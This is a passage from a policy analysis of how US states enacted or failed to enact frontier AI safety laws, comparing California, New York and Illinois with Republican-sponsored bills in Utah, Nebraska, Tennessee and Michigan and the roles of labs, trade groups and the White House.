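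The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew smoking was dangerous and hid it, and argued that policymakers need to see what developers know about their own models. It also recommended that developers report harmful incidents, and suggested protecting employees who reveal dangers even when nobody has broken a law. SB 53 does all of this, and its basic design owes a good deal to the group, as Wiener and Newsom both said.

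The September cuts are harder to attribute to the experts. They had called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone can't fully understand a new technology's risks. Committee staff cited this advice when they added yearly audits in July, but the September cuts removed them. The signed law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside assessors. Dropping the audits did not contradict the experts outright, because an audit of whether a company follows its own plan is narrower than the independent testing they had in mind.

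The experts had also called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable", citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. Legislators still raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the experts' warning to legislators and argued that the law should also cover risky models from small companies, so the trade groups didn't get everything they wanted either. The change benefited startups, and possible harm to startups had been one of the main complaints about SB 1047.

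One cut was consistent with the experts' advice. They had warned against publishing details of specific vulnerabilities, which is a fair reason to keep assessments of unreleased models confidential.

When Governor Newsom's office announced the signing, it quoted the group's three leaders, who wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Newsom praised the law for protecting communities while letting the AI industry "thrive". In his signing message, he called the report a roadmap and asked legislators to align the law with any federal standard at least as protective.

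### How the labs responded

The labs may also have come to accept transparency rules by 2025, so that a milder bill was one they could agree to and not just a concession they had extracted. Anthropic, the best example, told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety disclosures to get ahead. This argument is public-spirited but also commercially convenient, since the law would require Anthropic's rivals to make disclosures that Anthropic was already making.

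However, Anthropic had asked for more a year earlier. Its 2024 letter listed incentives to make safety plans effective as one of three essential parts of any framework. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval." It suggested stronger liability as one remedy. SB 1047 would have tied a developer's liability to the quality of its safety plan, while SB 53 sets modest fines for developers that break plans they write themselves. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", although it had thought SB 1047 was probably worth passing.

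OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks in 2024 too, as Anthropic pointed out at the time, but neither supported SB 1047. So publishing a framework voluntarily was not enough to make a lab accept regulation. It also mattered that legislators had reduced the legal duties to roughly what the labs were already doing.

OpenAI still preferred federal rules. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argued that California had a "direct stake" in nationally consistent rules because so many AI companies are there. At the September hearing on SB 53, Anthropic was the only lab to register a position. When Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked why the large platforms weren't taking one, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. No one appeared for Meta or for a venture capital firm. Their silence may have been grudging acceptance, but they risked little by it, because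 trade associations were there to object, among them the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta.

The associations thanked Wiener for his changes and asked for more. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and they called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. The Markup had noticed that in 2024 the big companies said little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections and concentrated on its testing and safety duties. After those duties were dropped, the whistleblower protections were among the strongest provisions left.

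On a more charitable reading of the changes, Wiener may simply have listened to critics who had sensible objections. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote in 2024 that they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, and they welcomed its public reporting. These provisions make up most of what SB 53 kept. But their objections don't account for the cut in SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, because the bill had already dropped the parts they disliked.

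### What happened to New York's bill

New York has no frontier lab headquarters, but its governor also weakened a bill. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto RAISE unless legislators agreed to replace its text with California's, according to MultiState. She at first treated this as her best offer, City & State New York reported, and talks seemed to have stalled before legislators won some changes. In December she signed the bill as passed, with a memo setting out the agreed rewrite. The state Senate approved the rewrite by 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

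The rewrite replaced New York's computation-based definition with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. But the final law is stricter than California's in some ways. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it lets the state's Department of Financial Services make and enforce detailed rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. Large developers must also disclose who owns them, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

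It is less clear in New York than in California which companies asked for the changes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry, and lobbyists had wanted the two states' laws to match. Hochul herself complained that the bill was too vague. She took her opening offer from a text that developers had already helped to soften in Sacramento. Much of the California labs' influence on New York's law may therefore have come from lobbying they did in their own state before Hochul began to negotiate.

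### Whether a home industry makes laws milder

The evidence that a home AI industry makes a safety bill more likely is weak. One of the three lab states, California, has had a full frontier safety bill (33 per cent), compared with seven of the other 47 states (15 per cent). If Wiener had never filed his bills in California, the rate in lab states would be zero, though several of the other states might then have had nothing to copy.

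The evidence that a home industry makes laws milder is a little better. California has most of the labs, and in most respects its law is the lightest of the three. New York's requires faster reporting and has a higher maximum fine, and Illinois's requires audits. The main exception is whistleblower protection, which New York's law lacks. But California's law also came first, so legislators in the other two states could add to a text that the industry had more or less accepted. That would produce the same ranking even if the labs' location made no difference.

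Legislators water down controversial bills on all sorts of subjects, so the weakening of these bills before they became law proves little by itself about the influence of a home industry. New York's example suggests that bills don't weaken much more, if at all, where the companies have their headquarters. An earlier version of RAISE had both audits and whistleblower protections, the final law has neither, and the fines fell by 90 per cent. Large AI companies can hire lobbyists in Albany as easily as in Sacramento.

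OpenAI supported Illinois's law in 2026, even though that law requires the audits California had dropped. This suggests that the labs' attitudes changed, at least after the first two laws had passed. If the home industry's influence were the only explanation, one would expect the labs to resist strict rules everywhere.

California's AI industry may also have helped SB 53 pass, because one of its companies, Anthropic, supported the bill. Newsom could point to that support when anyone said that no serious AI company could accept the bill. New York's legislators had no such company in their state, although Anthropic could have supported RAISE from San Francisco.

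### A dispute among Democrats

Party can't explain who was on which side. Wiener, Newsom, Pelosi and the eight House members who asked for a veto are all Democrats. In New York, Bores and Gounardes negotiated against a governor of their own party. Republicans played a smaller part. At the September hearing on SB 53, Dixon asked how legislators could know that the bill wouldn't stifle innovation, and then voted for it.

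House Democrats Lofgren and Eshoo said they had fought to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from federal preemption, but thought AI was different. After the veto, Lofgren praised Newsom and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). These Democrats usually defend strict state rules but made an exception for an industry unusually important to their state, although their doubts about the science could also explain their position.

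Democrats controlled both state governments throughout, so party control can't explain the differences between these bills, but it may still explain why both legislatures passed bills that a governor could then weaken. Newsom signed a frontier bill only after legislators had removed most of the duties that the companies disliked. The Republican-controlled Texas legislature also shrank a much broader AI bill before passing it in 2025, so governments of either party will cut back AI regulation.

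## Democratic-led states without a frontier lab

Illinois is the clearest test of whether a state needs its own frontier lab to pass a frontier safety law. New York also passed one without a lab, but the industry explanation could still apply there because of the state's investors and national press. That argument is much harder to make for Illinois. Democrats have unified control of Illinois and 13 other states without a lab, so the test should include what those 13 did.

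### The Illinois bills

No company that develops frontier models has its headquarters in Illinois, though the state has a respectable technology sector, mostly around Chicago. The medical AI company Tempus and several trading firms that rely on machine learning are based in the city, and Google and Salesforce have large offices there. The University of Illinois has one of the country's leading computer science departments, and Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research centre, runs one of the world's fastest supercomputers. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the state's bills through lobbyists they had hired in Springfield, the state capital.

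In spring 2026, Illinois legislators had several competing proposals on regulating frontier models, some with a version in each chamber. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) summarises them.

| Bill | What it would have done | Yearly outside audit | Lab that backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3312 / HB 4799 | Required safety plans and incident reports, and planned a public computing cluster called ILCompute | Not mentioned | None known |
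| SB 3261 / HB 4705 | Required safety plans, and child-protection plans for chatbots | Audits, frequency not stated | Anthropic |
| HB 3506 | Required a safety protocol, and a new risk assessment at least every 90 days | Yes | None known |
| SB 3444 | Protected developers from liability if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report | Not mentioned | OpenAI |
| SB 315 (became law) | Required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections | Yes, from 2028 | Both |

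SB 3312 was the closest to California's law and, like it, included a computing cluster. Unlike the other bills, SB 3444 would have made a developer that had published the required documents liable for a catastrophe only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported SB 3444 while Anthropic supported SB 3261, a split that Munis (2026) described in Fortune as the latest round of a feud between the two companies. OpenAI later called its blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

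Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from the suburbs north of Chicago, sponsored both SB 3312 and SB 3261. She presented SB 3261 in April at a subcommittee hearing that the chair, Senator Bill Cunningham, had called to find the best way forward among the many AI bills (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). Senators considered nearly four dozen AI bills over two long hearings that month.

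### How SB 315 became law

Illinois's AI safety bill, SB 315, began as a bill that made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Illinois Senate President Don Harmon filed it in January 2025. Illinois legislators keep bills like this in reserve so they can replace the text later and skip the early stages. SB 315 had been through two of its three Senate readings when it stalled in April 2025.

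On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that turned SB 315 into a frontier safety bill. Moore describes the new text as the product of negotiations among key stakeholders. Edly-Allen said she switched to it because of the "recommendations and red lines" from those negotiations. The amended bill kept the outside audits from her earlier bill but left out its child-protection rules.

The Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, just 16 days after the amendment, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) records. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in Chicago on July 6.

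Republicans were happy to share the credit for a popular bill, but there is little sign that they helped to get it moving. Eleven co-sponsored it, including the party's leader in each chamber. Of the eight senators, only Sue Rezin signed on before the Senate voted. The other seven joined between May 27 and May 30, when the House was passing the bill or already had. The three House Republicans joined on the day of the vote.

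### The reasons legislators gave

At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Edly-Allen said that Illinois would not wait for Congress. Representative Daniel Didech, the Democrat who carried the bill in the House, argued that the dangers were already real, citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

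None of these reasons depends on where the labs are. The closest thing to an argument from location was about customers. Legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the US market for AI, though they have about 20 per cent of the population. The 40 per cent figure is rough and comes from people promoting the law, but if it is close, developers can hardly avoid the three states.

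Pritzker's remarks also fit the idea that a Democratic governor can gain from a fight with the Trump administration. House Republicans don't seem to have viewed the bill as part of that fight, since none voted against it.

### What Illinois added

Most of SB 315 combines the two earlier laws, and its main addition is the audit. Its incident-reporting deadlines and maximum fines match New York's, and its whistleblower protections build on California's. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois went further than California by requiring large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously and to give those employees monthly updates.

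The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer above both the computing and revenue thresholds to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read them on its premises and restricting note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any significant departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

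The audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good. Suppose a company's plan says that it will withhold any model that scores above 90 per cent on a test of bioweapons knowledge. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and obeyed its rule, but the company would pass even if 90 per cent were much too high. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, made the same point to Dougherty and said that the next step should be for outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" and adds that several labs' plans are too vague to audit. An auditor can hardly check compliance with a plan that says a company "may" ask for expert advice.

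Still, the audit could have effects outside Illinois. Anyone in the country can read the published report. Developers can also comply by following an equivalent federal rule, as they can in California and New York, but Illinois accepts only a rule that requires audits at least as strict as its own. If Congress passed a weaker rule and left state laws in place, Illinois would still require the labs to be audited.

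### Why two labs supported the law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in California but supported Illinois's SB 315, a law with fines and audits. The company explained the change as a strategy for getting national rules. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel." Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said much the same in a May statement supporting the bill.

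*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists three things those laws should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns against "policy creep" beyond that list and says states should not carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

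Anthropic says it was the first lab to support SB 315. In a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats, Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, praised Illinois for pairing transparency with independent verification. According to The X Radio, he also told reporters he hoped other states and the federal government would build on the law. Google and Meta are not on the list of supporters, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both belong, opposed the bill.

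The labs' support makes Illinois a less clear test, because their lobbyists were active there even though the state had no frontier lab. CNHI reported that legislators pursued a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists," so the three laws are similar partly because the companies asked for it. If industry influence helped produce the Illinois law, it came from companies based in another state.

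### Whether the lack of a home lab helped

Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement in SB 315, while California legislators removed audits from SB 53. One plausible reason is that Illinois had no labs that could leave. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California, but the same warning would not have worried legislators in Illinois. Opponents of SB 315 instead made an argument that would have applied equally in California. Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. Two other trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, also called the requirement premature.

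However, the lack of a home lab was evidently not enough to protect an audit requirement. New York had no frontier lab to lose either, and its audit requirement was dropped in negotiations after the legislature had passed it. Dougherty writes that New York still requires a single audit, but Davis Wright Tremaine finds no such duty in the amended law.

The companies' change of position probably mattered more. By May 2026 two of the leading labs were willing to accept audits, and legislators had given the industry until 2028 to prepare for them. With that much support, California's legislature might have accepted the same audit clause. Being able to treat most of the text as settled also helped Illinois legislators.

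### Massachusetts

Massachusetts may show how far OpenAI's support for state laws extends. S 2630, the bill that copied California's text, has not become law, but in July 2026 the state Senate added stricter frontier rules, sponsored by Senator Barry Finegold, to a $575 million economic development bill. The Senate passed that bill on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

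The Senate's version, S 3228, would require yearly audits like those in Illinois. It would also require large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risk, update it every 180 days, and have a third party test their models for dangers within 30 days of each report. Wisor wanted Illinois to require this kind of testing next. In August, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan 2026) described the proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's audits only weeks before, which suggests that it was supporting a particular template and doesn't support states that want to go much beyond it.

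The Massachusetts House had passed its own version of the economic development bill, without any frontier AI rules, by 148 to 2 on July 8. Six negotiators from the two chambers, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the versions since July 30, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). They still had no agreement in early December, and the bill will die unless both chambers approve a final text by January 5, 2027.

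Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers of the Massachusetts legislature, so Republican opposition can't explain the delay in passing the rules. The delay doesn't show that House Democrats object to the rules either, because the Senate's package also changes a voter-approved tax rebate, which is controversial for reasons unrelated to AI. The House's lead negotiator has also said that legislators might not finish all twelve of the bills in similar talks. Massachusetts could easily become the fourth state with a frontier law, or drop the rules because of a dispute unrelated to them.

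### Connecticut, New Jersey, Vermont and Virginia

Connecticut came closest to passing a fourth frontier safety law. After failing twice to pass a broad AI bill, its legislators passed a narrower one, SB 5, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents startups. SB 5's whistleblower rules fall short of a full frontier safety law, but counting them would raise the number of laws from Democratic-led states without a lab from two to three.

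New Jersey has not passed a frontier safety law, and its bill A 5275 may not concern frontier developers. A MultiState map caption suggests otherwise, but it leaves out Illinois, so "New Jersey" is probably a mistake for "Illinois."

Neither Virginia's HB 713 nor its Senate companion, SB 365, is on Steptoe's August list of enacted laws. Virginia did enact HB 797, which orders a legislative commission to study whether independent organisations could check AI systems against best practices. The study might eventually help supply the kind of auditors Illinois needs, but the law puts no duties on developers.

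Vermont belongs in a different group because its governor, Phil Scott, is a Republican. Its partial bill, H.341, did not pass before the two-year session ended, but that is weak evidence of how such bills fare under unified Democratic control.

### The states that did nothing

Considering only New York and Illinois, which both acted, may make Democratic control look like a more powerful cause than it is. The table therefore includes all 14 states that had unified Democratic control in 2026 and no frontier lab.

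| What happened | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a frontier safety law | New York, Illinois | 2 |
| Had a full bill, not yet law | Massachusetts | 1 |
| Passed a law with only some of the usual duties | Connecticut | 1 |
| Had a bill that may concern frontier developers | New Jersey | 1 |
| Had a bill on general-purpose models, but not on catastrophic risk | Virginia | 1 |
| Had no frontier safety bill that trackers recorded | Colorado, Delaware, Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, New Mexico, Oregon, Rhode Island | 8 |

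The last row relies mostly on IAPP's March 2026 list, which includes AI bills in Colorado, Hawaii and New Mexico but marks none of them as covering frontier or foundation models. The other five states have no entries. The list could have missed a bill filed after March, or one from an earlier session that failed with little notice. A few such bills would change the count but not the overall pattern.

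Some of these states regulated AI in other ways. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems with a lighter one in May 2026 and restricted the use of AI in mental health therapy. Oregon passed a chatbot law that lets people sue, and Maine banned therapy chatbots. Their legislators were willing to regulate AI and apparently had the time, but they didn't take up catastrophic risk. Perhaps no legislator was interested in the subject, or no advocacy group raised it. Legislators may also have been content to rely on California's law.

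### Whether a lab is necessary and Democratic control sufficient

Illinois is strong evidence, for a single case, that a state does not need a frontier lab to enact a frontier safety law. It also avoids the dispute over whether to count New York's investors as part of the industry. A defender of the industry explanation could still argue that the first law needed a lab nearby, because Illinois legislators started from a text that California legislators had already negotiated with the labs, and they had the support of two of those labs when they voted.

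Democratic control is not enough even to get a bill filed. Only 3 of the 14 Democratic-led states without a lab (21 per cent) have had a full bill. Counting Connecticut's law and New Jersey's unclear bill would raise that only to 5 of 14. Washington doesn't appear to have had one either. Any effect of Democratic control seems to come mainly after someone has decided to file a bill.

Illinois is much better evidence of how these laws spread than of how they began, because it acted third and had two similar laws to work from. Interest in Illinois did predate any state's frontier law, since HB 3506 dates from early 2025, but California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 by then.

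## Republican bills in states without a frontier lab

Republicans have sponsored frontier safety bills in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Michigan, none of which has unified Democratic control or a frontier lab. Evidently, neither is necessary for a bill to be filed, but none of the bills has become law. Republican legislators may have disliked the idea, the Trump administration may have stopped them from acting on it, or the bills may have run out of time, as most bills do.

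### Utah

Doug Fiefia was a sales manager at Google and at the business software company Workday before he entered the Utah House in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In his first year he wrote a law that makes social media companies let users take their data to a rival service. The next year he filed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act.

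Much of HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), follows California's law. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk and puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and earn at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and send the office a quarterly summary of the risks from models they used internally. The maximum fine for repeat violations was $3 million, the same as New York's.

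The bill also required any of these companies to have a child protection plan if its own chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. A smaller company that built a companion chatbot on someone else's model would not have needed a plan.

A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on January 27, 2026. In the floor debate, Fiefia told colleagues about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) recounts that Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill. Circling a bill postpones debate but keeps it on the calendar. The House never voted on the bill.

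On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate. The office wrote that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The only reasons it gave were that the bill was "unfixable" and contrary to the president's AI agenda.

According to the action log in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, the House circled the bill on February 5, a week before the date on the memo, and the bill never left the House. Broadband Breakfast reported instead that the bill died in the Senate, and UPR reported that the House circled it a few days after the memo. Both errors make the memo look more decisive than it was.

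Earlier phone calls may still have contributed to the bill stalling. On February 15, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. According to a source, they offered no changes to make the bill acceptable, and one official said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make him happy. The bill stayed on hold until March 3, when the House sent it back to the Rules Committee, three days before the session ended.

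Utah's Republican leaders also raised objections. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about states telling the federal government what to do on national security. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reports that Republican leaders opposed regulating how companies develop AI, because developers might move to a country with looser laws. OpenAI had made similar arguments against SB 1047 in California. Fiefia replied that his bill didn't regulate development and only required companies to say how they would keep children and the public safe.

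Another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, suggests that HB 286 might have struggled even without the White House's involvement. HB 438 dealt only with companion chatbots, and Schultz had promised to move it forward. It passed the House 68 to 1, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. It then failed in the Senate 12 to 15, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438*, even though Cullimore co-sponsored it. Democrats hold only six of the Senate's 29 seats, so most of the votes against it must have come from Republicans. The legislature still passed a narrower Republican AI bill, HB 276, which Governor Spencer Cox signed on March 24, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

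Defying the Republican White House over his frontier safety bill doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. On June 23, four months after the White House denounced the bill, he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. State legislative primaries depend on many local issues, so the margin doesn't show how much those voters cared about AI.

### Governor Cox's position

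Cox, a Republican, might well have signed HB 286 if it had reached him. In February he said that regulation "should be left to the states," according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). By September he was asking Congress to act. In an open letter, he called for mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluations of the most advanced models, and a ban on selling China the components it needs to build such models (KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*). The first two were in HB 286. The third goes further than the bill, under which developers would only have had to describe how they use outside assessors.

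Cox cited the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. He said he was "embarrassed" by Congress's response to just about everything and didn't want a moratorium. On the day the letter came out, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that Cox and at least one other Republican governor disagreed.

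Republican support for these duties therefore extends beyond one junior legislator. But Cox was asking for a federal law, which a governor can support without having to sign anything the administration opposes.

### Nebraska

Nebraska senators Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn, both Republicans, introduced LB 1083 on January 15. Like Utah's bill, it combined a safety plan for the most advanced models with protections for children. Storer explained in the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083* that AI companies and independent experts had themselves warned of risks in both areas. Bebe Strnad supported the bill at the February hearing on behalf of the office of the state's Republican attorney general. Strnad said that it left technical decisions to developers but would let the state hold them to their own standards, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking Commerce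 and Insurance*.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) records that the committee advanced the bill 7 to 0, with one member absent. Storer also made it her priority bill for the session, which gives a bill a better chance of reaching the floor. White House officials then pushed Nebraska legislators for changes, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (April 2026), and legislators narrowed the bill to chatbots.

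That left it competing with a chatbot bill that was already ahead. Eliot Bostar, a Democrat on the same committee, had introduced LB 1185, which Google and several business groups supported. Legislators added it to LB 525, a bill on farm data, and passed the package on April 10. FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* lists 49 votes in favour, one from every member of the legislature. A week later, LB 1083 was among the bills the legislature indefinitely postponed, as it usually does with bills left over at the end of a session.

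Nebraska's Republicans regulated AI in 2026 through a Democrat's bill that the industry liked. They may have had nothing against Storer's original bill, but once it covered only chatbots, they had little reason to spend floor time on it. Storer has since proposed a study of what Nebraska should do about AI's risks to public safety, according to PRIA's *Interim study to examine the current status of artificial intelligence legislation*.

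### Tennessee

Tennessee's bill got further than the others. Senator Ken Yager and Representative Jason Zachary, both Republicans, introduced it with one set of duties for frontier developers and another for chatbot companies. The House removed the frontier duties just before passing the bill 94–0 in April, so the vote doesn't show Republican support for a frontier safety law. The table compares the original bill with the version the House passed, using the summaries in BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* and the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026).

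| | As introduced | As the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers with $500 million in revenue | Public safety plan on catastrophic risks | No duties as developers |
| Chatbot companies with $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users | Child safety plan | Child safety plan |
| Incidents that companies must report | Catastrophic-risk and child-safety incidents | Child-safety incidents only |
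| Penalties | Higher for frontier developers than for chatbot companies | Up to $50,000 per violation |

At a committee hearing on April 7, Yager said that the White House had called that morning and that he was amending the bill "at the suggestion of the White House." He said the new version did not regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer. Only chatbots."

So no Republican-controlled chamber has passed a frontier safety bill. The committee votes in March, when Tennessee's bill still had its frontier duties, are better evidence of what the state's Republicans thought. According to LegiScan, the bill passed a House subcommittee 7 to 0, the Commerce Committee 20 to 0 and the Government Operations Committee 11 to 0. A yes vote in committee is a weak commitment, since a member can expect others to change or stop the bill later. Still, 38 votes to none is hard to reconcile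 with the idea that Republican legislators find these duties unacceptable.

The narrowed bill had also died by April 24. The Senate sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee on April 15, the day before the House vote. The House's version reached the Senate on April 20 but got no further than a first formal step. The White House had already got the changes it asked for, so its opposition doesn't obviously explain why the narrowed bill failed. Other groups were still lobbying. On April 13, the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (2026), which campaigns against public spending and regulation, had urged House members to reject the bill. Tennessee's legislators may also have preferred to wait. They turned a Democratic bill on companion chatbots into an order for a state commission to study AI regulation, which became law.

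### Whether xAI's data centre mattered

Tennessee has no lab headquarters, but xAI's largest data centre is in Memphis. If legislators feared losing that investment, an industry explanation might still apply to Tennessee.

xAI would have been one of the few companies with duties under the original bill. Two of the three models that Epoch AI counted above the 10^26 threshold in May were xAI's, and its parent company, SpaceX, earns far more than $500 million a year. The data centre would have made no difference to those duties, because the bill applied to companies according to what they had trained and how much they earned. Moving the computers from Memphis to Mississippi would not have freed xAI from it. Legislators don't always reason that way, of course, and the trade group NetChoice did warn them that the bill would harm "Tennessee's Innovation Economy."

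There is no good evidence that xAI or its data centre influenced the narrowing of Tennessee's bill. Axios, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* and the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, all attribute the change to the White House, and none mentions xAI. Nebraska's legislators made much the same change to their bill without an xAI data centre to protect. The narrower Tennessee bill would probably still have covered xAI's chatbot, Grok, so the company would have gained only partial relief. xAI could have lobbied in private, but lobbying isn't needed to explain what happened to the bill.

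### Michigan

Michigan's HB 4668 is the oldest of the four bills and the only one without child-protection duties. Its sponsor, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican. Her party controls the House, while Democrats hold the Senate and the governorship. The bill would require the largest developers to publish a safety protocol for catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year.

A Michigan House committee cleared the bill in September 2025, three months before Trump's executive order against state AI laws, but it has not become law. Bills in Michigan carry over through the two-year legislative session, so this one has until the end of December 2026, though a bill pending this long is unlikely to pass in the last few weeks.

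Michigan is a useful comparison because there is no report of the White House calling anyone there. House Republicans in Washington had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws that spring, so federal hostility to such laws was already public, and Michigan's Republican leaders may have been responding to it. They may instead have had other priorities or seen little point in sending an AI bill to a Democratic Senate.

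### Why the bills included child protection

The bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee combined catastrophic risk with child protection, two subjects that don't obviously belong together. A plan to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon has little in common with one to stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to harm themselves.

One reason for the pairing was that the executive order said the administration's proposal for overriding state AI laws should exempt state child safety laws. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bills in several states, told Tennessee's AI advisory council that the bill fell within the order's exceptions because it focused on child safety and transparency and set no rules for how companies build their models.

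Child protection also attracted allies who would not have supported a bill about catastrophic risk alone. The Utah Parent Teacher Association backed HB 286, and its explanation in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* is almost entirely about children. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders calling the bill "the bare minimum." Fiefia's launch statement claimed that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported the bill, according to UtahPolicy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, though polls released by a bill's supporters usually show strong support. Still, child safety is popular with voters of both parties, and a legislator can explain it with a story about one family.

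The pairing may have helped in committee, where the three bills met no opposition in any recorded vote. But Michigan's bill cleared a committee without the pairing, and there are too few cases to say more.

Combining chatbot and frontier duties in one bill did not win over the White House or the industry. The memo on HB 286 did not distinguish between the bill's two halves. NetChoice told Tennessee's legislators that the order's exception was narrow and did not cover public safety plans, disclosures about catastrophic risk or fines on frontier developers. In Nebraska, CCIA (2026), the trade association that had also opposed California's and Illinois's bills, objected that the two subjects "require fundamentally different regulatory approaches" and should not share a single plan. Whatever CCIA's motives, this is a reasonable point about drafting, because the chatbot duties concern a product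 people use every day, while the frontier duties also cover models a company has not released.

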